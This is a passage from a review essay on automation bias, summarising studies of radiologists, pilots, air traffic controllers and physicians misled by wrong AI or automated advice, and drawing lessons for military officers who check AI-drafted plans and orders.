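The same readers coped much better with false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, the share they cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, highlighted this contrast in an editorial that Hall quotes. However, the AI round always came second, and in that round the readers called back fewer women in both sets of cases, even the set that the AI had flagged. Some of the missed cancers may therefore come from a general reluctance to call women back on the second reading. A control group that read twice without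 AI would have shown this effect.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second when the AI missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 when they worked unaided. Taib and colleagues take this as a sign that readers searched less. The change is small compared with the loss of 32 points, and some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and decided it didn't matter.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues had described both possibilities long before, in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009). They studied computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. A reader may stop searching early because they assume the software will mark anything important. A reader may also notice a faint sign but, because the software left it unmarked, require it to be stronger than usual before acting. Alberdi and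 colleagues objected to calling these effects complacency because they could occur in readers who said they mistrusted the tool.

Prompts in the right place help. RSNA (2025) describes a 2025 eye-tracking study in which AI made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer and led them to spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. If the AI's marks draw radiologists' attention, they will pay more attention to a cancer it has marked and may pay less to one it has missed.

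*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without prompts from computer-aided detection (CAD) software. The original study had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis ranked the readers by Youden's index, which is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. For the 44 lower-ranked readers, prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, which is less than one extra cancer detected per reader. But for the six best readers, prompts lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 harder cancers, or about two more missed cancers per reader.

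One explanation is that the software may also have tended to miss the hardest cancers. Weak readers would have missed these anyway, but strong readers would have caught some of them unaided, so they had more to lose. Pesapane recalls that American clinics adopted CAD widely before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the benefit the clinics had assumed. That software is now outdated, but in the 2026 results, with a modern system and different experts, failing to mark a cancer has the same effect.

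### Doubting the advice and following it anyway

An expert's low opinion of AI may not change what the expert does. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with suggested diagnoses, two of them wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

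The radiologists judged the advice better than the other doctors did. Wrong advice lowered their quality ratings by 1.0 on the study's scale, compared with 0.4 for the other doctors. Only the radiologists rated advice significantly lower when it was labeled as AI. But their diagnostic accuracy depended just as much on the advice. Radiologists did 40.1% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors did 37.5% better. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy.

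Individual results varied widely around these averages. About 28% of the radiologists correctly diagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% got both wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. Radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall, but neither experience nor anything else Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would be misled by wrong advice. As in the Dratsch experiment, nobody read the X-rays without advice.

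Wariness seems to help more when a reader's only job is to check. Many screening programmes use double reading, where a second reader reviews the first reader's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Overall, an AI and a human together were less accurate than two humans (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI called back more healthy women at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

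### Why experience sometimes predicts nothing

The largest of these studies found no effect of experience. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. The radiologists gave each abnormality a probability from 0 to 100, sometimes after seeing the AI's figure and sometimes without it. Yu and colleagues measured how much closer to the truth the AI brought each radiologist's probabilities. The effect ranged from about 1.3 points further from the truth to 1.4 points closer.

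Radiologists' gains from AI assistance were not predicted by having more than six years' experience, specializing in chest imaging, or having used AI tools before. When Yu and colleagues used all three factors to divide the radiologists into a half predicted to gain more and a half predicted to gain less, the two halves had almost identical average gains.

This result seems to contradict the Dratsch experiment because Yu and colleagues measured something different. They compared experience levels on the overall effect of AI, pooling good and bad predictions, most of which were good. In about 176,000 of the aided judgments, the AI's figure was within 20 points of the truth and slightly improved the radiologists' accuracy. It was more than 80 points off in only 371, where it increased their error by almost 17 points. Veterans could have resisted those 371 predictions far better than juniors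 without visibly changing the average. The study therefore shows that experience is a poor guide to who should be given AI, but it doesn't establish who is safest when the AI is badly wrong.

Yu and colleagues also showed that luck can distort studies of the most skilled people. If a radiologist reads thirty scans unusually well without AI, partly by luck, she will probably do worse when she reads them with AI, and the AI will appear to have harmed an excellent reader. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured each person's skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another. Skill then did not reliably predict who benefited. Without this precaution, a strong but false link appeared, in which weaker radiologists seemed to gain the most. Luck may also account for part of the harm to the six best readers in the Povyakalo study, because they were ranked on the same data used to measure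 the harm. A study of officers would have the same problem if it picked out the best planners by their unaided scores and then measured how far those scores fell with AI.

Dratsch's results are harder to reconcile with those of a closely similar experiment that he also co-authored. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists give a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. The radiologists were correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their errors did not vary significantly with how often or how recently they had read mammograms.

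The most likely reason is that the study had few real specialists. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and only 26% read more than 20. In Dratsch's experiment, too, a few more years of experience made almost no difference, and the advantage appeared only in the group that averaged 15 years. The 92 radiologists were also poor at choosing when to disagree with the AI. When they departed from its suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time.

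The evidence on every side of this dispute comes from too few experts. The CAD study's finding that top readers were harmed is based on six people, the finding that expertise protected against false aneurysms is based on three, and the Milan finding that seniority helped is based on two. The difficulty of the cases also matters. In Gaube's experiment, wrong advice had a large effect on readings of two X-rays that involved known blind spots, the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. Experts learn about these areas because everybody misses things there, and a wrong suggestion makes it easier not to look.

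Much of the remaining disagreement fits the distinction between commission and omission errors. Specialists did well when the AI flagged something harmless, because they could examine it and dismiss it, but badly when it missed something dangerous. In staff work, if an AI draft wrongly reports an enemy obstacle at a ford, an engineer officer can check the ford. If the draft omits a minefield, the engineer may be no more likely than anyone else to ask about it.

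### Explanations and heat maps

Many systems explain their suggestions, usually with a heat map that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the suggestion. Studies of whether these explanations help have had mixed results. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave one group of radiologists a heat map, a second group a heat map and a chart of the patient's and the image's characteristics, and a third group no explanation. The three groups made about the same number of errors. A video about the pitfalls of AI had no significant effect either.

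In Milan, by contrast, heat maps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, from 36.1% to 17.8%. The least experienced improved the most, from 41.7% to 20.0%, while the most experienced still followed wrong advice in about one case in six. The round with heat maps always came last, so practice may have helped. The researchers also created the errors artificially by altering the AI's category. The heat map probably still reflected the AI's original computation, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. When the AI itself makes an error, its heat map is likely to reflect that error. Pesapane himself warns that a heat map shows where the system looked but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

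In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations with the AI's verdict reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy images) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the verdict. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement must have come from healthy images. The explanations therefore helped the radiologists dismiss false alarms but did not reduce the number of lesions they missed.

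Explanations that make the reader compare alternatives look more promising. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews two such designs. One presents evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and made people's trust match the system's reliability more closely. The other shows similar past cases instead of a coloured overlay, which improved accuracy, especially among specialists, who presumably had more to compare the cases with. But these two experiments had only 10 and 16 participants.

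The style of an explanation can also win trust. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about several ways an AI could explain its assessment of how far a cancer had spread. They most trusted the kind of explanation that followed their own clinical reasoning. A simpler kind let them check individual lesions, and their confidence in the AI fell when this exposed an error. For an officer, the first kind resembles a draft that follows the order and vocabulary of doctrine, while the second is closer to a list of the map references and sources behind each claim.

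### From a category to a paragraph

Each of these suggestions was just a number, a mark or a diagnosis. The studies therefore show that a wrong answer can mislead professionals without any persuasive writing, but not how much such writing would add to the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

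*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 imaginary breast cases written by ChatGPT. The trainees read each case as a structured report, with no image. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a sentence interpreting it. Two breast radiologists checked the cases and decided on the right answers, and the researchers prepared a right and a wrong version of each estimate.

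The ten trainees in their first three years chose the right next step for the patient in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The ten in their fourth or fifth year, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. The senior trainees rated their confidence in right estimates at a median of 5 out of 5 and in wrong ones at 1, while the junior trainees gave medians of 4 and 3.

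This protection is much stronger than Dratsch found, even though the trainees had far less experience than his veterans. However, the errors were easier to catch. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and half of all the estimates were wrong, so an attentive trainee would soon have learned to distrust them. The trainees also had written reports, whereas readers in the British experiment had to find the cancer themselves. When the AI called a cancer low-risk, the senior trainees could compare that estimate with a description of the suspicious lesion, and they did not fall for the error.

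Whether an officer can catch an error in an AI draft depends partly on whether the draft includes the evidence that contradicts it. An engineer can catch the contradiction if a summary describes a steep, soft riverbank and then concludes that heavy vehicles can cross there, but can't catch it from the text alone if the model has left the riverbank out. Radiologists in these experiments always had the evidence, as the scan itself or a full description, and had one question to answer about it. An officer who reads an AI summary of a forty-page order may have only the summary, which makes dozens of claims, most of them correct.

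## Pilots and air traffic controllers using fallible automation

A pilot can often check a computer's warning as directly as a radiologist can check a scan. If the computer reports an engine fire, the engine's gauges should show signs of it too. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that researchers first described automation bias in aviation. There they could count how often people acted on a warning that the instruments beside it contradicted.

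### Students who knew the gauges were right

The baseline comes from non-pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes experiments that her group at the University of Illinois at Chicago ran with Kathleen Mosier. In one, 80 students completed eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

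The researchers told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. On average, the students followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They could have avoided all these commission errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

The aid also failed to announce six events, and its users missed an average of 2.44 of them. Students without an aid missed only 0.18 of the same six, so the events were easy to notice for anyone watching for them. Having the aid therefore caused nearly all the omissions.

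The students were still better off with the aid. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They responded correctly 94% of the time when the aid gave a right direction, and followed it 65% of the time when it gave a wrong one. That is a gap of 29 points, not much better than officer A's 20. Anyone who checked each direction against the gauges would have had a gap close to 100.

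The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directions were correct when the real figure was 94%. Those who thought it was wrong more often made fewer commission errors, while those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more. But they answered these questions after the flights, so noticing an error could have lowered their opinion of the aid as easily as a low opinion could have helped them notice errors.

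### Airline pilots and a false engine fire

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a similar test in which airline pilots flew a simulator of a modern cockpit with screens in place of most dials. Some automated functions failed without warning, which gave the pilots chances to make omission errors. At one point the computer also displayed an engine-fire message while the engine's other readings stayed normal.

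Pilots in a simulator shut down an engine after a message indicated a fire, although they said on a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough by itself to establish that there was one. When describing their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown, which the researchers called phantom memory. The radiologists in Gaube's study similarly rated AI advice lower but relied on it as much as everyone else.

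Phantom memory makes officers' accounts of their own checking less reliable. An officer who approved a wrong march time may sincerely remember comparing it with the map when he never did. He will then learn little from the error, and an after-action review may record the check as done.

Longer experience did not help these pilots, and may have gone with worse performance. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. But a pilot with more flight hours is usually older, knows more about flying and has spent more time with automation that worked. Time with working automation could teach a pilot to stop checking it, even as the pilot learns more about engines. *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (Inside Science, 2014) reports that long reliance on automation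 may also weaken the thinking skills pilots need in unexpected situations.

This result is weak evidence that expertise makes people less safe, because it is a correlation among qualified airline pilots, with no beginners for comparison. But it counts against the assumption that a long career protects people from omissions, as do the cancers that the experienced British mammogram readers missed.

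The researchers also tried making some of the pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Looking back through the results, they found that pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, had double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only weak evidence that officers would make fewer errors if they felt more responsible for the drafts they approve, because careful people may both check more and feel more responsible, and the researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned comparison had failed.

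Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Airline pilots may have gained nothing from the same treatment because licences, check rides and the prospect of an investigation already hold them accountable. If so, adding another signature block to an order would do little to prevent errors by a major who already expects to answer for it, though it might help a new lieutenant.

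### Why a steady machine is harder to watch

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed in 1993 that a machine's pattern of failures affects how well people watch it. Their participants, who were not pilots, did several flight tasks at once. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally failed to deal with a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

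Participants noticed 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was steady. In a further experiment, people who only had to watch the engine detected failures very well whether the reliability was steady or not, so the failures were easy to see. Participants missed them when other work constantly occupied their hands and eyes, because a system that behaved consistently gave them no reason to look away from that work.

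Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling this complacency. Someone with four things to watch can't look at all of them constantly, and should look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong. An operator who divides attention sensibly will still miss some brief, rare failures. To show that operators are complacent, a researcher must work out how often a good operator would look and show that the people studied looked less often.

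For a headquarters, the objection changes who is to blame more than it changes the risk. An operations officer who has a radio to answer and a briefing at six may be right to read an AI draft quickly if the drafts have been sound all week, but will still miss the one bad phase line. Rarer errors are harder to catch, as with the Moses questions.

In 1998, Singh, Parasuraman and others compared pilots with non-pilots on this kind of task. The pilots caught more of the automation's failures, but they too caught fewer when it was steadily reliable. They resemble the imaginary majors, who were better planners but no harder to mislead. In their 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it.

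It is less clear how long a good record must last before people relax. In a later experiment by Manzey's group, students were about as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones as after twenty. If five are enough, an officer could come to trust a new AI tool during its first morning in the headquarters.

### Missing more with help than without it

Two experiments compared how skilled people performed with an aid that failed and with no aid. In one, published in 2001, Scott Galster and Parasuraman had pilots fly a simulator while watching for engine faults. The pilots missed more faults with an alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. The faults and the flying were the same in both conditions, so the pilots had the skill to find the faults they missed with the system.

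Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman reported much the same in 2005 for experienced air traffic controllers. Controllers watch a radar display for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will pass too close to each other. The researchers gave them an automated aid that predicted conflicts in simulated traffic. The controllers detected conflicts better and found the work less demanding when the aid was reliable, but if it missed a conflict, they were less likely to notice it than when working without the aid.

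The controllers were professionals who had the radar display, and their job was to find what the aid had missed. An officer who receives an AI list of deadlines from a forty-page order also has the order itself, but may be worse at finding a missing deadline than they would be without the list. Neither experiment included beginners, so automation might have reduced beginners' performance even more.

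Wrong advice had a similar effect in a 2001 simulator experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Pilots had to deal with ice building up on either the wings or the tail. One aid identified the kind of icing, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was right, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, because they followed the advice even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

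Pilots direct their attention better as they gain expertise. In a 2008 experiment that Manzey and colleagues cite, expert pilots gave more attention to the relevant cues when something had failed, and pilots who gave those cues more attention made more accurate decisions. This skill should protect people from bad advice, but an aid can undermine it by giving an expert an answer before the cues have led the expert to question anything.

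### When the computer proposes the plan

A staff's main work is producing a plan, which is very different from handling engine warnings or traffic conflicts. In 1994, Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy studied a much more similar task. They asked 30 airline pilots to revise flight plans en route, for instance to avoid bad weather, using different versions of an experimental planning program. In one version, the pilots sketched their own routes and the program worked out the consequences. In another, the program proposed a route itself.

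The program's model of the world was incomplete, as any planning program's is, so some of its proposals were poor. Pilots who received a proposal explored fewer alternatives, and some accepted a poor plan they might otherwise have avoided. They had the weather and route information they needed to reject it, and they were qualified to judge it, since choosing a safe route is part of an airline pilot's job.

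The chess experiments left open whether a machine's plan could hold an expert's attention as firmly as the expert's own first idea. The evidence from airline pilots suggests that it can. A flight plan also resembles a course of action more closely than an alarm does, because it has many parts, nobody can check it against a single gauge, and it can be workable but still worse than a plan nobody thought of. For example, an officer may read a plan for a river crossing, find nothing false in it, and never consider the bridge ten kilometres upstream.

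Sketching a route first also differs from what the radiologists did in Milan. They made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, which gave them little protection, but they had only a category to defend. A planner who has drawn a route can compare it with the computer's, and has already looked at the ground between the two. This is only a reason to expect a benefit, since the 1994 experiment did not test people who finished their own plan before receiving the machine's.

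The form of the help also mattered in other studies, though not always in the same way. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. Ericka Rovira and colleagues found the same pattern in 2007 with simulated command and control decisions, where accuracy fell furthest below the unaided level when a wrong aid named a single best choice. A language model that summarizes enemy activity may therefore be safer than one that recommends where to counterattack, even if both are wrong equally often.

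However, Manzey and colleagues found no such difference when they compared three aids: one that only diagnosed a fault, one that also listed the repairs, and one that carried them out once the operator agreed. Between 36% and 50% of each group accepted the same wrong diagnosis, and the rate was lowest in the group with the most automated aid. With 14 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. In a case study comparing Airbus and Boeing, Kahn and colleagues also conclude that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

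### Looking without seeing

People can act on a machine's wrong advice because they don't look at the evidence against it, because they look but decide to believe the machine, or because they look but fail to take the evidence in. Each fault needs a different remedy, and for a long time researchers could not tell them apart.

Skitka tested whether people give a computer's report more weight than other evidence. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft and hearing a bang. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. She told the students how reliable the computer and the gauges were, changed those figures between questions, and asked which engine they would shut down. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer and followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the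 commission errors in her simulator came mainly from not checking the gauges.

The students had as much time as they wanted and did not have to find the contradiction themselves, which is most of the work in a real cockpit or headquarters. The result still offers some hope for the design of AI drafts. If a draft showed each march time beside the distance and planned speed, an officer would not have to decide to look for them.

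Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. All but a control group had an automated aid. To see a tank level, flow rate or history graph, the students had to click on it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds, so the researchers could record what the students looked at. The researchers had also worked out which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis, which gave them the standard of good checking that Moray and Inagaki had demanded.

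By that standard the students checked well. They looked at 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working properly, though they skipped more steps when a check was complicated. But 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis. In the control group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly without an aid.

Only seven of those 18 students had skipped a necessary check. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

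In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Eleven people had accepted it. Six of them had not checked everything, and four had checked everything but couldn't correctly report what the readings showed. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much too low. Only one person knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

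The sample was only eleven people, all of them students, but pilots have done something similar. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 eye-tracking study in which pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong.

If many errors get through in this way, a checklist gives weaker protection than it appears to. A captain can tick "times checked against map" after looking at both without taking them in, and the tick will look the same as one made after a proper check. A deputy would learn more by asking the captain to give the distance from memory. Expertise could help, because someone who knows what a number should be is more likely to notice a wrong one, but these experiments did not compare experts with beginners on this point.

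### What training changed

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it in either experts or beginners. Skitka's second simulator experiment gives that conclusion some support. She tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. She told some that they could check the aid's directions and others that they must. Half saw the word "Verify" with every direction.

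Neither these measures nor the presence of a second person had a significant effect. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but the second also had multiplication problems to solve. This made the pairs a fair model of a busy cockpit, and of a headquarters where the second reader also has an annex to finish. Skitka adds that automation bias persisted in a parallel simulator study with two-pilot crews, though that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

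One kind of training in the same experiment did reduce commission errors. A third group of students, who were taught specifically how omission and commission errors arise and how to avoid them, made 2.59 commission errors on average out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. That is a third fewer, but they still followed more than two in five of the wrong directions. The training did not reduce omission errors.

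The difference makes sense because a student who has learned about commission errors is reminded to check whenever the aid gives a direction. When the aid gives none, nothing prompts the student to look. Similarly, officers who have heard a lecture on AI errors may read a march table more suspiciously and still not notice that the model has left out a minefield.

Letting people see an aid fail had a larger effect. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey showed in 2008 that students who had seen an aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail. But about a fifth of the participants still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

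Manzey and colleagues tested this again in their second experiment in 2012. All 88 students knew that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those students (4.5%) accepted it, compared with nine (20.4%) of the students who had never seen the aid fail. Because these numbers are small, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

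The early failure also affected the students' behaviour for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust fell sharply, then recovered slowly as the aid got the next diagnoses right. But they went on checking 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to do so. A survey of how much officers trust their AI tools might therefore miss a difference in how carefully they use them.

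The review's claim is strictly true, because no training in these experiments eliminated errors, but it is too pessimistic as advice to a commander. Skitka's lesson on specific errors helped, and the 2012 experiment, which Manzey ran after co-writing the review, suggests that seeing a failure can help more. Later evidence from radiology also favours experience over warnings. Rezazade Mehrizi's warning video did not help, while Dusunceli Atman's senior trainees, who repeatedly saw wrong estimates, resisted them.

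These successes may not last as long outside the laboratory. The life-support experiment ran for a few hours, but according to the paper, people in real jobs develop their habits over months and years. An officer who saw an AI tool invent a control measure in January may be less wary by June, after reading two hundred sound drafts. The students also met the same kind of failure twice, and a staff that has learned to look for wrong distances may still miss an omitted deadline.

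The students could also settle any doubt with a few clicks, because the readings were always right. When an officer can do the same, by measuring a route or opening the original order, practice with planted errors should make her more like officer C. But she has no such reading to tell her whether the enemy will defend the far bank. On questions like that, seeing the model fail could just make her more suspicious of everything it produces, including its correct answers.

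## Professionals checking text written by language models

Text from a language model rarely comes with a separate instrument reading to check it against. A doctor who reads that a patient's fever and rash point to a particular disease has to judge the claim from memory, look it up or work through the case again. An officer reading a draft estimate is in much the same position. Experiments with written AI advice therefore resemble staff work more closely than experiments with scans or cockpit warnings do. Most of the experiments with written advice have used physicians.

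### Physicians who had taken the course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside ordinary medical references. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the recommendations, but about 70% of the participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

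Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The first group listed the right disease first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors lowered performance only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 23 points. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it is unclear how much worse physicians did with the wrong advice than they would have done alone.

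The main results also don't separate senior physicians from junior ones. They show that physicians can still make many errors after a 20-hour course. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

### Experts with little to lose

A larger experiment did compare people with different amounts of medical knowledge. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 623 members of the public whether moles in photographs were cancerous. An AI system gave a verdict on each of 12 photographs and was wrong on two. Some participants saw only the verdict and the system's stated confidence. Others also read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

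When the AI was wrong, the bare verdict lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, while the verdict with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 8.6 points with the bare verdict and 13.4 with the explanation. The explanation made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, much as officer A would. In one case the AI wrongly classified a mole as cancerous, and the explanation was that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but a layperson could not tell how much weight to give it in that photograph.

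Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. After the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, published *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes expertise as a firewall.

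The firewall is less impressive than it sounds, because the physicians' first answers, given without AI, were right only 11.5% of the time. Bad advice could therefore turn few right answers into wrong ones. Doctors who score 80% unaided might lose a great deal of accuracy, as the mammogram readers in the British experiment did.

Xu and colleagues tried to settle the matter by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed a participant as deferential if the participant was right only on cases the AI also got right. More students than physicians met this definition. But a student who can't recognize Lyme disease will fail the cases the AI got wrong, even without the AI's influence. Because the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill, the students' lower skill could explain the difference.

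The order mattered for the physicians too. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's verdict and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. This fits the advice to form a view before opening the draft, though the order made no difference to final accuracy once everyone had seen the same information. The Milan radiologists also gained very little from forming their own view first.

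Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians performed best when given a prediction without an explanation. With written explanations, they scored only about eight points lower, a difference that could be chance. This difference is too small to justify removing the reasons from AI drafts for experienced officers.

### Does confident wording sway experts less?

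Fluent prose may have persuaded the public, but the written explanations also gave reasons, and people may have followed those instead. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their instructions may have made the language model's tone more confident, and they could not separate the effect of that tone from the other effects.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of confident wording. That would require giving experts and novices the same wrong claim with the same reasons, worded confidently for some readers and hesitantly for others. A 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues did part of this. It found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure". But Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, point out that this kind of research has not considered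 whether different users respond differently.

Either result is plausible. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, argues that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced reader treats the explanation as part of the evidence. But an expert may also have learned to take a professional style as a sign of sound work, while a lieutenant who barely follows the vocabulary of an intelligence annex may be equally impressed by all of it.

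Whether readers can check the reasons for advice probably matters more than its tone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Explanations written by a language model worked best of the kinds of support compared. Participants who read them agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers and answered correctly in 47.5% of the cases where it was wrong. They therefore accepted at most 52.5% of its wrong answers. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was at least 36.7 percentage points, nearly twice officer A's.

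The same kind of text had made laypeople worse at judging moles when the AI was wrong. The difference is probably that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find a flaw in the argument without knowing any law. A layperson can't check a claim about a mole's border that way. Similarly, an officer can reason through a model's explanation of why one company must cross before another, but needs to know the ground to judge its explanation of why the bank will support tanks.

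### Citations that seem to support the answer

If checkable reasons help, citations should help even more. Developers often connect a language model to a library of documents so that it retrieves relevant passages and cites them in its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built such a system for skin disease, called CORA, and tested it on 46 physicians from 21 countries. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after residency (specialist training).

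Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, the physician chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed the original choice. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the physicians responded very differently to a CORA answer depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported it.

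| | A citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |
| Gap | 11.7 points | 26.0 points |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer from CORA almost always kept their own. When they did see support, they gave up a correct answer about two times in three. Their trust in citations was sensible on average, because CORA was right much more often when its citations supported its answer. The passages that misled them were about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

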